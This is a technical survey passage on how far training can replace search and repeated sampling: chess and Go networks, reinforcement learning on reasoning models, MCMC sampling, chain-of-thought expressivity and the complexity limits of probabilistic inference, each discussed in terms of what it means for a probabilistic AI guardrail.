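Search-free chess has improved since. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters on games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 positions per move. The design suits the geometry of the board, for instance by letting the network relate squares a rook's move apart. Playing its first choice after one forward pass, the network reached a rating of 2,374, compared with 2,299 for Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, and used about a fiftieth of the arithmetic. Evaluating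 the position after each legal move and choosing the best added 92 points, bringing it to 2,466, but took about twenty times as much computation. If Ruoss and colleagues' network, which played in both tournaments, is a fair link between them, the best search-free player is still about 245 points below the Stockfish used to train that network, and about 470 below Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position.

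Imitating search may itself be part of the obstacle. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that a search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search afterwards. The training games also contain positions that searching players reach, while a player without search reaches different ones through its blunders. They trained the Chessformer network further on games it played against itself without search, rewarding it based on the results. The best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8. The gain is real but small, and some of it is probably luck because this version was the best of many.

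These ratings depend heavily on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network scored 2,299 against programs and 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the same network at 2,505 against Stockfish, below the 136-million-parameter version at 2,584, although the larger network originally rated higher. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested one in slow tournament chess. The closest thing to an offline record is in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), where a Leela network using single forward passes won all five games against a human rated above 2,100.

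Comparisons within one set of opponents are more reliable. Each row below shows the effect of adding search to one network. Ratings in different rows may use different scales.

| Network | Without search | With search | Search per move | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations | Ruoss and colleagues |
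| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations | Ruoss and colleagues |

The return on search falls as the search gets longer. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a very small chess network (6.3 million parameters) for two and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. Its rating was 1,658 without search. Searching with 100 simulations added about 800 points. Going to 1,000 simulations added another 469, going to 10,000 added 189, and going to 100,000 added 137, for a final rating of 3,251. Search can improve a small network a lot, and a modest search provides most of that improvement.

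Search adds less to a better network. Monroe and colleagues' network beat an older Leela network of about the same size by 278 points when both played their first choice. When both searched, the advantage fell to a little over 100 points, so search closed more than half of the gap. Both search and the better network still added strength. All leading engines search, including Stockfish and Leela. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their April 2026 ratings as 3,652 and 3,444, on yet another scale.

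Search can help by producing training targets or by choosing moves during play. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) compared these roles in MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero, on tasks ranging from simulated robots and Atari games to 9×9 Go, and found that planning helped mostly in training. This result favours amortization, but it averages over many tasks in which a quick reaction is good enough. The table shows how much search during play still helps in the games that require the most looking ahead.

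### Search that the model writes out

In all these systems, a separate program runs the search and uses the network to guide it. A network can also learn to carry out the search itself, as text. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) tested both arrangements with one model, a transformer of 2.7 billion parameters trained on written records of chess, Hex, Connect Four and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. Given a position, the model lists legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, then names the best.

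With external search, an ordinary tree search program calls the model at every new position. In chess the model also tracks the board, so the search needs no chess engine. The chess rating rose from 2,923 without search to 2,988 with 100 simulations, 3,131 with 500 and 3,209 with 2,000. With a model this large, 2,000 simulations took about 12 minutes per move.

For internal search, Schultz and colleagues trained the model on small search trees written as text, with Stockfish's evaluations of the positions. The prompt specifies how many moves ahead to look and how many alternatives to consider at each step. The model then writes the tree and chooses a move in a single response, without an outside program. Playing strength rose as they asked for larger trees. In one example, the model initially ranked a losing move first, but switched to the only winning move after writing out the replies to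 its top three candidates.

The internal version only partly fits the idea of absorbing a search. The model has learned the search procedure in its weights, so it needs no separate search program, but it still has to carry out the procedure for each position. A language model needs one forward pass for each token it writes, so a longer tree takes more passes. Much of the computation per query therefore remains after amortization.

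Search added the most points in Connect Four, by far the simplest of three games. Compared with the model's most basic way of choosing a move, 100 simulations added 244 points in Connect Four, 171 in Hex and 118 in chess, though each game has its own scale. Schultz and colleagues suspect that the games' complexity explains the differences but leave the question open.

### What the network has learned

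A network that plays well in one pass might rely on a vast stock of rules of thumb, or it might do some looking ahead within the pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found look-ahead in Leela's network. They chose puzzles in which the best move only makes sense in light of later moves. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board, so they could replace one square's numbers with those from a slightly altered position and measure how the network's preference for the right move changed. The effect was unusually large for the square where a piece would land two turns later. They also found components that carry information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. A simple classifier using the network's internal numbers predicted the best move two turns ahead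 with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network considers several lines at once, though how much it does so varies strongly from position to position.

Training on the results of searches therefore produced a network that does a little searching itself, in a fixed number of layers. This helps explain its success on new positions, but it also suggests a limit, because a pass through 15 layers can't look arbitrarily far ahead. Miłosz and colleagues' results for the Chessformer network are consistent with such a limit. They tested it on puzzles with a forced checkmate in one to five moves and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. It solved 99.9 per cent of the mates in one, 98.8 per cent of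 those in two, 92.6 per cent in three, 77.2 per cent in four and 58.0 per cent in five.

The solve rate falls partly because longer puzzles offer more chances to go wrong, but the first move also gets harder to find as the mate gets further away. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after one correct move, so dividing the solve rate for each length by the rate for the length one move shorter gives a rough estimate of how often the network gets the first move right. The estimates are 99 per cent for a mate in two, 94 for three, 83 for four and 75 for five.

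### Positions where the habit is wrong

Some failures are unrelated to depth. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out which move a Leela network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer, but later layers replaced it with a wrong one. Some of the discarded moves began a checkmate in two. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed that the look-ahead was working normally in these positions.

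Sandmann and colleagues attribute the error to a bias toward safe moves. In 87 per cent of the positions they studied, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually favoured a quiet move. Most sacrifices are bad moves, so this bias is sensible on average, but it leads to errors in the rare positions that people collect as puzzles. When the researchers shifted the network's internal state away from this bias, it found the right move in 72 per cent of the cases. The training target did not cause the error, since a full search would have put almost all its weight on the solution.

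Very little extra computation would have caught most of these errors. The same network also estimates who will win, and in 97 per cent of the cases it rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it chose. Comparing the two positions takes a couple of forward passes. Miłosz and colleagues likewise found that the solution was the Chessformer network's second choice in 71 per cent of its failures. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, 400 simulations raised Leela's puzzle score from 88.6 to 99.6 per cent, so search removed all but about one in thirty of its errors.

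Retraining on the difficult cases worked less well. Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of the Chessformer network on puzzles alone. Its puzzle score rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, the best in their study, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. A developer who fine-tuned a guardrail on rare dangerous cases would likewise have to check whether it got worse at handling other cases.

Search can't repair every error, because it relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The opponent plays poor Go by ordinary standards. It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer save it.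 The opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and strong human players learned to beat it the same way without a computer's help. More search reduced KataGo's losses but didn't eliminate them.

The two failures call for different remedies. Leela's network proposed the wrong move but could recognize the right one, so looking one step ahead was enough. KataGo misjudged the ring itself, so it also misjudged every position in its search tree that contained the ring, until the search got close enough to the capture to reach it. In Scientist AI's slower mode, the Predictor likewise evaluates what the Explainer proposes, so this mode should help when the Explainer's proposals are wrong but could leave the Predictor's own errors uncorrected.

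### From games to questions about the world

The analogy Bengio and his co-authors draw with Go holds for computation, but expert iteration also benefits from things a board game provides automatically.

Exact rules seem to be the least important part of a game search. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), MuZero searched with a model of the game that it had learned from experience, and it still reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go. Schultz and colleagues' model also had to keep track of the chess board by itself during search, and it updated the board correctly 99.6 per cent of the time even on randomly generated positions unlike any real game. But both systems learned from games that followed the true rules, and a model of the world learned from human text would have no comparably reliable source to correct it.

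A more serious problem is that many statements that matter to a guardrail, such as whether a plan would have caused harm if someone had carried it out, never get a recorded result. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate, and over millions of games these results correct the network's evaluations. Expert iteration works because the search, grounded in those results, reliably chooses better moves than the network alone. If it didn't, distilling the search would not improve the network. In Go, the search is nearly guaranteed to improve on the network, but experiments would have to establish whether the Explainer reliably improves on the Predictor's first answer.

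Self-play also supplies as many positions as the computers can handle, and they resemble the ones the player will face. Scientist AI's practice questions would be just as plentiful, but they would reflect its own model of the world and may not resemble the hardest queries a guardrail receives.

Finally, a network can play chess well without evaluating every move accurately, because it only has to rank a good move first. In one of Ruoss and colleagues' smaller experiments, a network that solved 83 per cent of puzzles agreed with Stockfish on the best move in only 63 per cent of positions, and its ranking of all the legal moves correlated weakly with Stockfish's (0.26, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation). A guardrail, however, needs accurate probabilities. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a 5 per cent probability of harm, and two actions have true posterior probabilities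 of 8 and 16 per cent. If a network estimated these at 2 and 4 per cent, it would rank the actions correctly, but the guardrail would allow both.

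## Repeated sampling from language models, and how far training replaces it

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, so asking the same question twice can produce a wrong answer and then a right one. Repeated sampling draws k answers to one question and then picks among them, either by a vote, which returns the most frequent answer, or with a verifier, which scores the candidates. A verifier can be a set of tests for a computer program, a proof checker or another network trained to judge answers. Picking the candidate with the highest score is called best-of-k sampling.

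Repeated sampling doesn't require a game board or a search tree, so it is the easiest kind of test-time compute to apply outside games. In principle, it is also easy to amortize by training the model until its first answer is as good as the best of k samples. Reinforcement learning does roughly this, and researchers have measured how much of the benefit of repeated sampling it moves into the weights.

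### What k tries are worth

The chance that a single try is right is called pass@1, and the chance that at least one of k tries is right is called pass@k. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of answering correctly on each independent try, the chance of at least one correct answer in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. A user gets that accuracy only with a way to recognize the correct answer, since on average 19 of the 20 are wrong. A vote would usually fail here, because the correct answer loses if any wrong answer comes up more often.

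Over a whole set of questions, the share solved rises much more slowly with extra tries than the formula suggests. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gave 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, meaning one trained to predict text but not trained further to solve problems. Single tries were right 10 per cent of the time. If every problem had had a 10 per cent chance of being solved on each try, 16 tries would have solved 81 per cent of them, but they solved 30 per cent.

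The reason is that success rates differ widely between questions. Suppose the model's success rate is 9.9 per cent on one question and 0.1 per cent on another, for an average of 5 per cent. After 20 tries, it has an 88 per cent chance of having solved the easier question and a 2 per cent chance of having solved the harder one. The average is 45 per cent, whereas the formula gives 64. After 100 tries, the model has almost certainly solved the easier question, so any further progress has to come from the harder one, where its chance is still below 10 per cent. The average is then 55 per cent, whereas the formula gives 99.

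Majority voting over the same 16 answers per problem solved about 17 per cent of the problems, so it recovered only about a third of the gain from 10 to 30 per cent.

Extra samples can even do harm when the verifier is unreliable. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a case simple enough to solve by hand. A system learns a linear relation from noisy data and draws k predictions from its posterior, and a judge favours the prediction closest to its own estimate. If the judge's estimate of the relation is nearly right, the error keeps falling as k grows. If it is far enough off, there is a best k, beyond which more samples can increase the error, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a prediction that matches the judge's mistake. The paper also found a best k when small language models answered school mathematics problems and other models graded the answers.

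### A small model with many tries against a large model with one

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues studied whether extra computation per question could replace a bigger network. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on competition problems, which they sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 tries. They trained versions of the model to revise their own answers and to score each step of a solution. Easy problems gained most from revising one answer several times, while harder ones often needed a mix of revisions and new attempts. Choosing the best method for each level matched the performance of plain best-of-k with as little as a quarter of the computation.

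They then compared this model with one about 14 times larger that answered once, at equal total computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and answering takes about two. If M is the ratio of the models' sizes and R is the number of tokens the model will generate in its lifetime divided by the number it trained on, the small model can multiply its computation per answer by

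M + 3(M − 1)/R

With M at 14 and R at 0.16, that is a factor of about 258. With R at 22, it is about 16, because the saving on training is spread over many more answers.

The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems, and when it had few answers to produce. The larger model did better on hard problems and when R was high. On the hardest problems, extra computation per question hardly helped. Sampling could therefore replace training where the model already had a fair chance of success, but creating that chance required a larger model. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because the budget excluded the 2,048 tries used to grade each problem's difficulty and the large model got only one try. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported a larger gap, with a 1-billion-parameter model using well-chosen search to beat a 405-billion-parameter model on a set of 500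 competition problems. The best method again depended on the model, the verifier and the problem's difficulty.

Snell and colleagues took their trained models as given. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked which model to train if users will sample from it repeatedly. The usual guide, the Chinchilla rule, recommends about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. This minimizes the model's prediction error for a given amount of training compute, but doesn't account for the compute needed to produce each answer.

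Roberts and colleagues' Train-to-Test laws add the number of tries to the calculation. With the same computation per question, a model half the size gets twice as many tries. Using the average success rate would overestimate pass@k, so they let the rate vary from question to question and fitted the spread. They fitted the laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

The laws recommend much smaller networks trained on much more text. In one test, every model had the same training compute and could use, across all its tries, about as many operations per token as one pass through a billion-parameter network. On LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, the best model under the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter had 455 million parameters and reached 27 per cent with two tries. A network of 37 million parameters, trained on about 3,100 tokens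 per parameter, reached 50 per cent with 27 tries. Small, heavily trained models scored higher on all eight tasks, although on one of them both scores were below 0.2 per cent. The advantage persisted after fine-tuning.

With training compute and compute per query both held equal, many passes through a small network did better than one or two passes through a large one. This counts against treating a single forward pass as the natural end point of amortization. But these pass@k scores assume a perfect verifier, which a guardrail would often lack. The models are also tiny by current standards, and Roberts and colleagues plan to test larger ones.

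### Training can make each extra try worth more

In Hex, training replaced search at a steady rate. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, describes a model in which training also changes how quickly extra tries pay off. Each question has its own level of noise, and a few questions are extremely noisy. The system learns the average answer from N noisy examples, and a try succeeds if a fresh draw of the answer lands close enough to the system's prediction. The share of questions still unsolved after k tries then falls roughly as

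k^(−b), where b is the smaller of β and γ(N)

Here β depends only on how common the very noisy questions are, and γ(N) grows as training reduces the system's error. Cutting the failures tenfold takes 100 times as many tries when b is 0.5 and ten times as many when b is 1. Training raises b until b reaches β, and further training lowers the curve without making it steeper.

As a practical rule, computation should go into training while b is still rising, and more tries should be favoured once b has levelled off. Levi tested the prediction on images that people label inconsistently, and on a small language model trained on a larger one's solutions to between 10 and 6,309 school mathematics problems. In both cases the curve became steeper with more training data until its steepness levelled off. The theory covers only a linear model with a perfect verifier, and Levi notes that a stronger network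 might also shift the limit β.

The benefit from sampling can therefore grow even when training succeeds at amortizing inference. An undertrained network fails on many questions that aren't especially hard, and extra samples on those questions mostly don't help. The questions that a well-trained network still fails have inherently noisy answers, which no amount of training makes predictable. A posterior network could answer these correctly by giving a wide distribution, without having to guess the exact answer.

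### Reinforcement learning as amortized sampling

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the standard method for training language models to solve mathematics and coding problems. For each training question the model writes a group of answers, often eight or sixteen, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO, a widely used version, training then makes each answer more or less probable according to

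(reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

If two of eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to write the right ones on its first try. This is close to expert iteration, except that a sampler and a checker replace the tree search.

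Under this formula, if all eight answers are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For a question with a success rate of 0.1 per cent, only about one in 125 groups of eight will contain a right answer. Training should therefore mostly improve the model on questions it could already solve occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others. If training amortized 256 tries completely, the trained model's pass@1 would equal the base model's pass@256. The table gives the percentages of problems solved.

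| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, training nearly tripled pass@1 but left it more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Five other training algorithms left gaps of a similar size. The table also shows that between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 points on new ones. Further training continued to replace repeated sampling, but increasingly on problems the model had already seen.

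Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions more efficiently but doesn't add solutions that the base model couldn't find. Given many tries at the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base Qwen2.5-7B model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained version solved. On a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed. Lucky guesses explain only part of the base model's success, since for most of the hard problems it solved, at least one of its solutions had valid reasoning.

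The evidence is more mixed for their stronger claim, that training narrows the set of problems a model can solve. After 150 training steps, the differences from the base model at 256 tries are small and depend on the algorithm, and three of the six algorithms score slightly above the base model on new problems. The narrowing is clearer after 450 steps. A problem is "out of reach" only for a given number of tries, because with enough tries even random text would contain a solution.

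By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. A model that learns from its own samples can learn only what those samples contain, so a better sampler or teacher gives it more to learn. AlphaGo Zero did keep improving far beyond its random starting point, but Yue and colleagues suggest that language differs because there are vastly more possible texts than moves in Go. A language model has to start from what it learned in pretraining, and most departures from that produce nonsense and earn no reward.

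*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the limit, arguing that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base. ProRL, a 2025 paper on much longer training runs, argues the same. A curriculum orders training problems from easy to hard, which is a natural remedy when every answer in a group is wrong. Yue and colleagues themselves leave open whether a model trained at a larger scale would overtake the base model.

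### What the training changed

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show roughly how many tries training can replace. In a run with up to 512 answers per problem, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems from 10.3 to 19.8 per cent. The base model needed four tries and a perfect verifier to reach 20.8 per cent, so training replaced nearly four tries and the checking of them. The number of tries replaced was about the same for Qwen3-8B, which is twice as large. But the trained 4B model's answers were twice as long, at about 6,500 tokens against 3,250, so the saving in computation was closer to twofold than fourfold. At 256 tries, the trained model no longer had an advantage, scoring 61.4 per cent against the base model's 61.6.

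To find out which changes mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained models side by side. They used the trained model's preferred next token wherever it differed from the base model's, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The preferred tokens differed at only about 4 per cent of positions, but using the trained model's choices there recovered 90 per cent of the gain in pass@1. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35 per cent of the gain.

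The rest was harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, yet a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" at likely places cut the base model's accuracy from 10 to 4.5 per cent. Training had added a small number of decisions to the weights. These decisions depended on everything written so far, and no simple rule that Zhang and colleagues tried could replace them.

The hybrid also complicates the conclusion that Yue and colleagues drew. In 256 tries it solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, significantly more than the trained model alone, whose answers were much less varied. Some of what the model learned through reinforcement learning therefore helped solve more problems, even though the trained model's own pass@256 had not risen. It is less certain that the hybrid beat the base model, since the confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points.

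### A Markov chain in place of training

If reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of answers that were already probable, a sampler should be able to do the same without training. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which Bengio and Hu had ruled out as a basis for reasoning. They sampled complete answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model, so an answer twice as probable as another under that model comes up 16 times as often.

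Low-temperature sampling, which sharpens the choice of each token separately, has a different effect from sharpening whole answers. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 40 per cent, and another leads to either of two solutions with probability 30 per cent each. If sharpening raises probabilities to the fourth power, token-by-token sharpening gives the openings weights of 0.4^4 and 0.6^4, so the second is chosen 84 per cent of the time. Sharpening whole answers gives them weights of 0.4^4 and 0.3^4 + 0.3^4, so the first is chosen 61 per cent of the time, because it leads to the most probable complete solution. To sharpen whole answers, the sampler must account for how each opening is likely to continue, which takes a lot of computation to do directly.

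Their algorithm writes the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random earlier position, uses the model to regenerate everything from there, and accepts or rejects the new version by comparing probabilities. It does this ten times before starting the next block. It uses no verifier. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got these results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens generated per query |
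|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain sampling | 49.6% | 1× |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | about 1× |
| Base model, Markov chain | 74.8% | about 9× |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | about 1× |

The chain recovered 87 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning, but two thirds of the improvement came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation. The chain itself added 6 points and used nine times as many tokens. On a set of programming problems unlike those used in training, the chain beat the trained model by 57 to 54 per cent. Training had specialized the model, whereas the chain worked on whatever query it received.

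The multiplier on computation per query also grows in proportion to the length of the answer, so with the same settings an answer of 6,500 tokens would take about 85 times the usual computation. Karan and Du estimate that running the chain once on each question in a dataset generates about as many tokens as one round of reinforcement learning on that dataset with eight answers per question. Only the training carries over to later questions.

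The chain fell well short on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues ran the same sampler on three base models and compared it with ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature. The sampler recovered between 18 and 27 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500. On AIME it gave no consistent improvement, and the share of the 4B model's responses with no final answer rose from 12 to 22 per cent. Sharpening accounts for much of what training adds on problems the model often solves anyway, but little of what it adds on difficult ones, at least with ten rewrites per block.

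Better samplers could change this. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, argue that the chain wastes most of its rewrites on passages where the model has little uncertainty, so they concentrate rewrites on uncertain tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, partly from developing candidates in parallel, which presumably reduces latency more than total computation. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026), several chains exchange drafts and beat best-of-k for the same number of tokens. All of these methods rely on amortization. A chain that started from random text would never find a proof, but a trained language model proposes rewrites good enough for a few dozen steps to help, much as a chess network makes a short search useful.

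Sharpening is a drawback in a system that is supposed to report probabilities, because it exaggerates the differences between them. If three theories have posterior probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, raising these to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 100 per cent gives 94, 6 and less than 0.1 per cent. That helps when the aim is to name the best theory, but a guardrail that averaged over the sharpened probabilities would almost ignore the third theory, even if it was the only one that predicted harm. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that sharpening can also combine badly with drawing several answers, since samples that resemble one another may all agree on the same mistake. Reinforcement learning similarly reduced variety in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where 16 answers to a problem had 15.6 different openings on average before training and 3.2 after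 it.

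## What one forward pass cannot compute and reasoning steps can

Repeated sampling gives a language model many independent tries at a question, whereas the steps in a written chain of thought build on each other, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Some calculations need many steps in a row, and one forward pass can perform only a limited number.

A transformer is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen in a large model. Each layer updates the network's internal numbers for all the input tokens at once, using the results of the layer below. A longer question gives each layer more parallel work but adds no layers, so the number of sequential steps stays the same. When the model writes a token, the program feeds it back in and runs the whole stack again, so a chain of 500 tokens takes 500 passes, one after another. On each new pass, the bottom layer can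 use a result that previously existed only near the top.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested this limit with a puzzle in which they could choose how many steps the answer required. The puzzle can be pictured as a twelve-sided die that rotations can bring into 60 orientations. The question lists a series of rotations and asks for the die's final orientation. Small transformers that had learned to write down the orientation after each rotation were right every time, for lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written orientations with filler before the answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the same as the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing.

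They also trained networks to answer without writing anything, and gave them the correct running result at every position during training so that they had plenty to learn from. A two-layer network could track about the first 8 rotations, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. Longer lists did not change these numbers much.

He and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach on it. A transformer that runs a fixed number of times can't exceed this ceiling, however it is trained. The limit holds for twenty passes as well as for one, so it also applies to Monte Carlo averaging over a fixed number of samples. Scientist AI's slower mode would exceed the ceiling only if the Explainer wrote more for harder questions.

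The theorem concerns questions that grow without limit, but real questions have a definite size. Each doubling of depth let the small networks track nearly four times as many rotations. In principle, a network can do even better by combining neighbouring rotations in pairs, then combining the results, which reduces 1,024 rotations to one in ten rounds. A model with dozens of layers should therefore have ample depth for short lists. Yet when He and colleagues put the puzzle in words to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, it got at most 3 per cent right without its chain of thought, even with only four rotations. With its chain of thought, it got 62 per cent. Too few layers can't explain the failure on four rotations, because two layers were enough for eight. The large model had never learned to do this calculation without writing out the steps.

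### How much each length of reasoning adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can compute with different amounts of written reasoning. The table gives their results for a question n tokens long.

| Reasoning tokens | What a transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of fixed-depth circuits | Deciding which of two symbols occurs more often |
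| About log n | At most slightly more | No known practical case |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do | The die puzzle |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way links | Getting from one web page to another by clicking |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time | Solving systems of linear equations |

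The proof behind the lower rows shows that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. It assumes a somewhat idealized transformer in which each attention head, the component that gathers information from other tokens, averages equally over the tokens it selects and excludes the current one. The network can also normalize a chosen part of its internal numbers rather than all of them. The limits in the upper rows don't need these assumptions, but they rely on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists accept, for instance that fixed-depth circuits can't simulate every finite-state machine. They also assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

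These results concern the best possible weights, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal remark that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is likely to be intractable in practice.

Building on such results, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems, adding parallel computation isn't enough, and AI progress requires more steps in sequence. They compare easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but several people could finish an easy one faster by filling in different blanks at the same time. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so extra people would have to wait.

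Liu and colleagues define a serial problem more strictly than He and colleagues do. They count the die puzzle as parallel because the pairwise method needs so few rounds. Their examples of serial problems are systems with no known shortcut of that sort. One is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which eight simple rules determine each new row from the last. Another is a set of colliding billiard balls, which can be arranged so that their collisions carry out any computation. In general, predicting such a system far ahead apparently requires computing the intermediate states.

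Liu and colleagues argue that a shallow network can make up for missing depth with width, but that it would need exponentially many weights and exponentially much training data. In Hex, ten times more training made up for fifteen times less search. If Liu and colleagues are right, amortized inference cannot make a similar trade on the hardest serial problems. They concede that a problem can be serial in general while most cases that come up in practice are easy, and that a parallel method may give an approximate answer that is good enough. For example, a guardrail asked about billiards would rarely need the position of every ball.

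### Queries that no amount of training makes quick

Probabilistic inference also faces a limit unrelated to layers. A Bayesian network, like the one for the lawn, rain and sprinkler, is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each variable. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating them is NP-hard too.

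Even a rough estimate of a probability can be hard to compute. Suppose a lock has 30 switches and a wiring diagram that determines which settings open it. Someone sets the switches at random and tosses a coin. An alarm sounds if the coin lands heads and the setting opens the lock, or if the coin lands tails and a fault occurs, which has probability 2^(−60). The problem is to estimate the probability of heads given that the alarm has sounded.

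If even one of the billion or so settings opens the lock, the answer is over 99.9999 per cent, because a lucky setting is far more probable than the fault. If no setting opens it, the answer is zero. We could therefore still tell whether the lock can be opened from an estimate that is off by 49 percentage points. Deciding this for an arbitrary wiring diagram is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

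These proofs are about algorithms that start from scratch, whereas a posterior network starts with weights that may have taken a great deal of computation to train. Complexity theorists model that advantage by giving an algorithm a string of advice, which can be the result of any amount of prior computation and may depend on the size of the question but not on the question itself. A trained network's weights are advice in this sense. P/poly is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. If networks of polynomial size could answer every query about Bayesian networks quickly, even approximately, every problem in NP would be in P/poly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite tower of problem classes built on top of NP, would then collapse to its second level, which hardly any complexity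 theorists expect.

This argument doesn't depend on training compute, so the limit would hold even after unlimited training. Written reasoning of polynomial length doesn't remove it either. For the hardest queries, either the network or the work per query has to grow faster than any polynomial.

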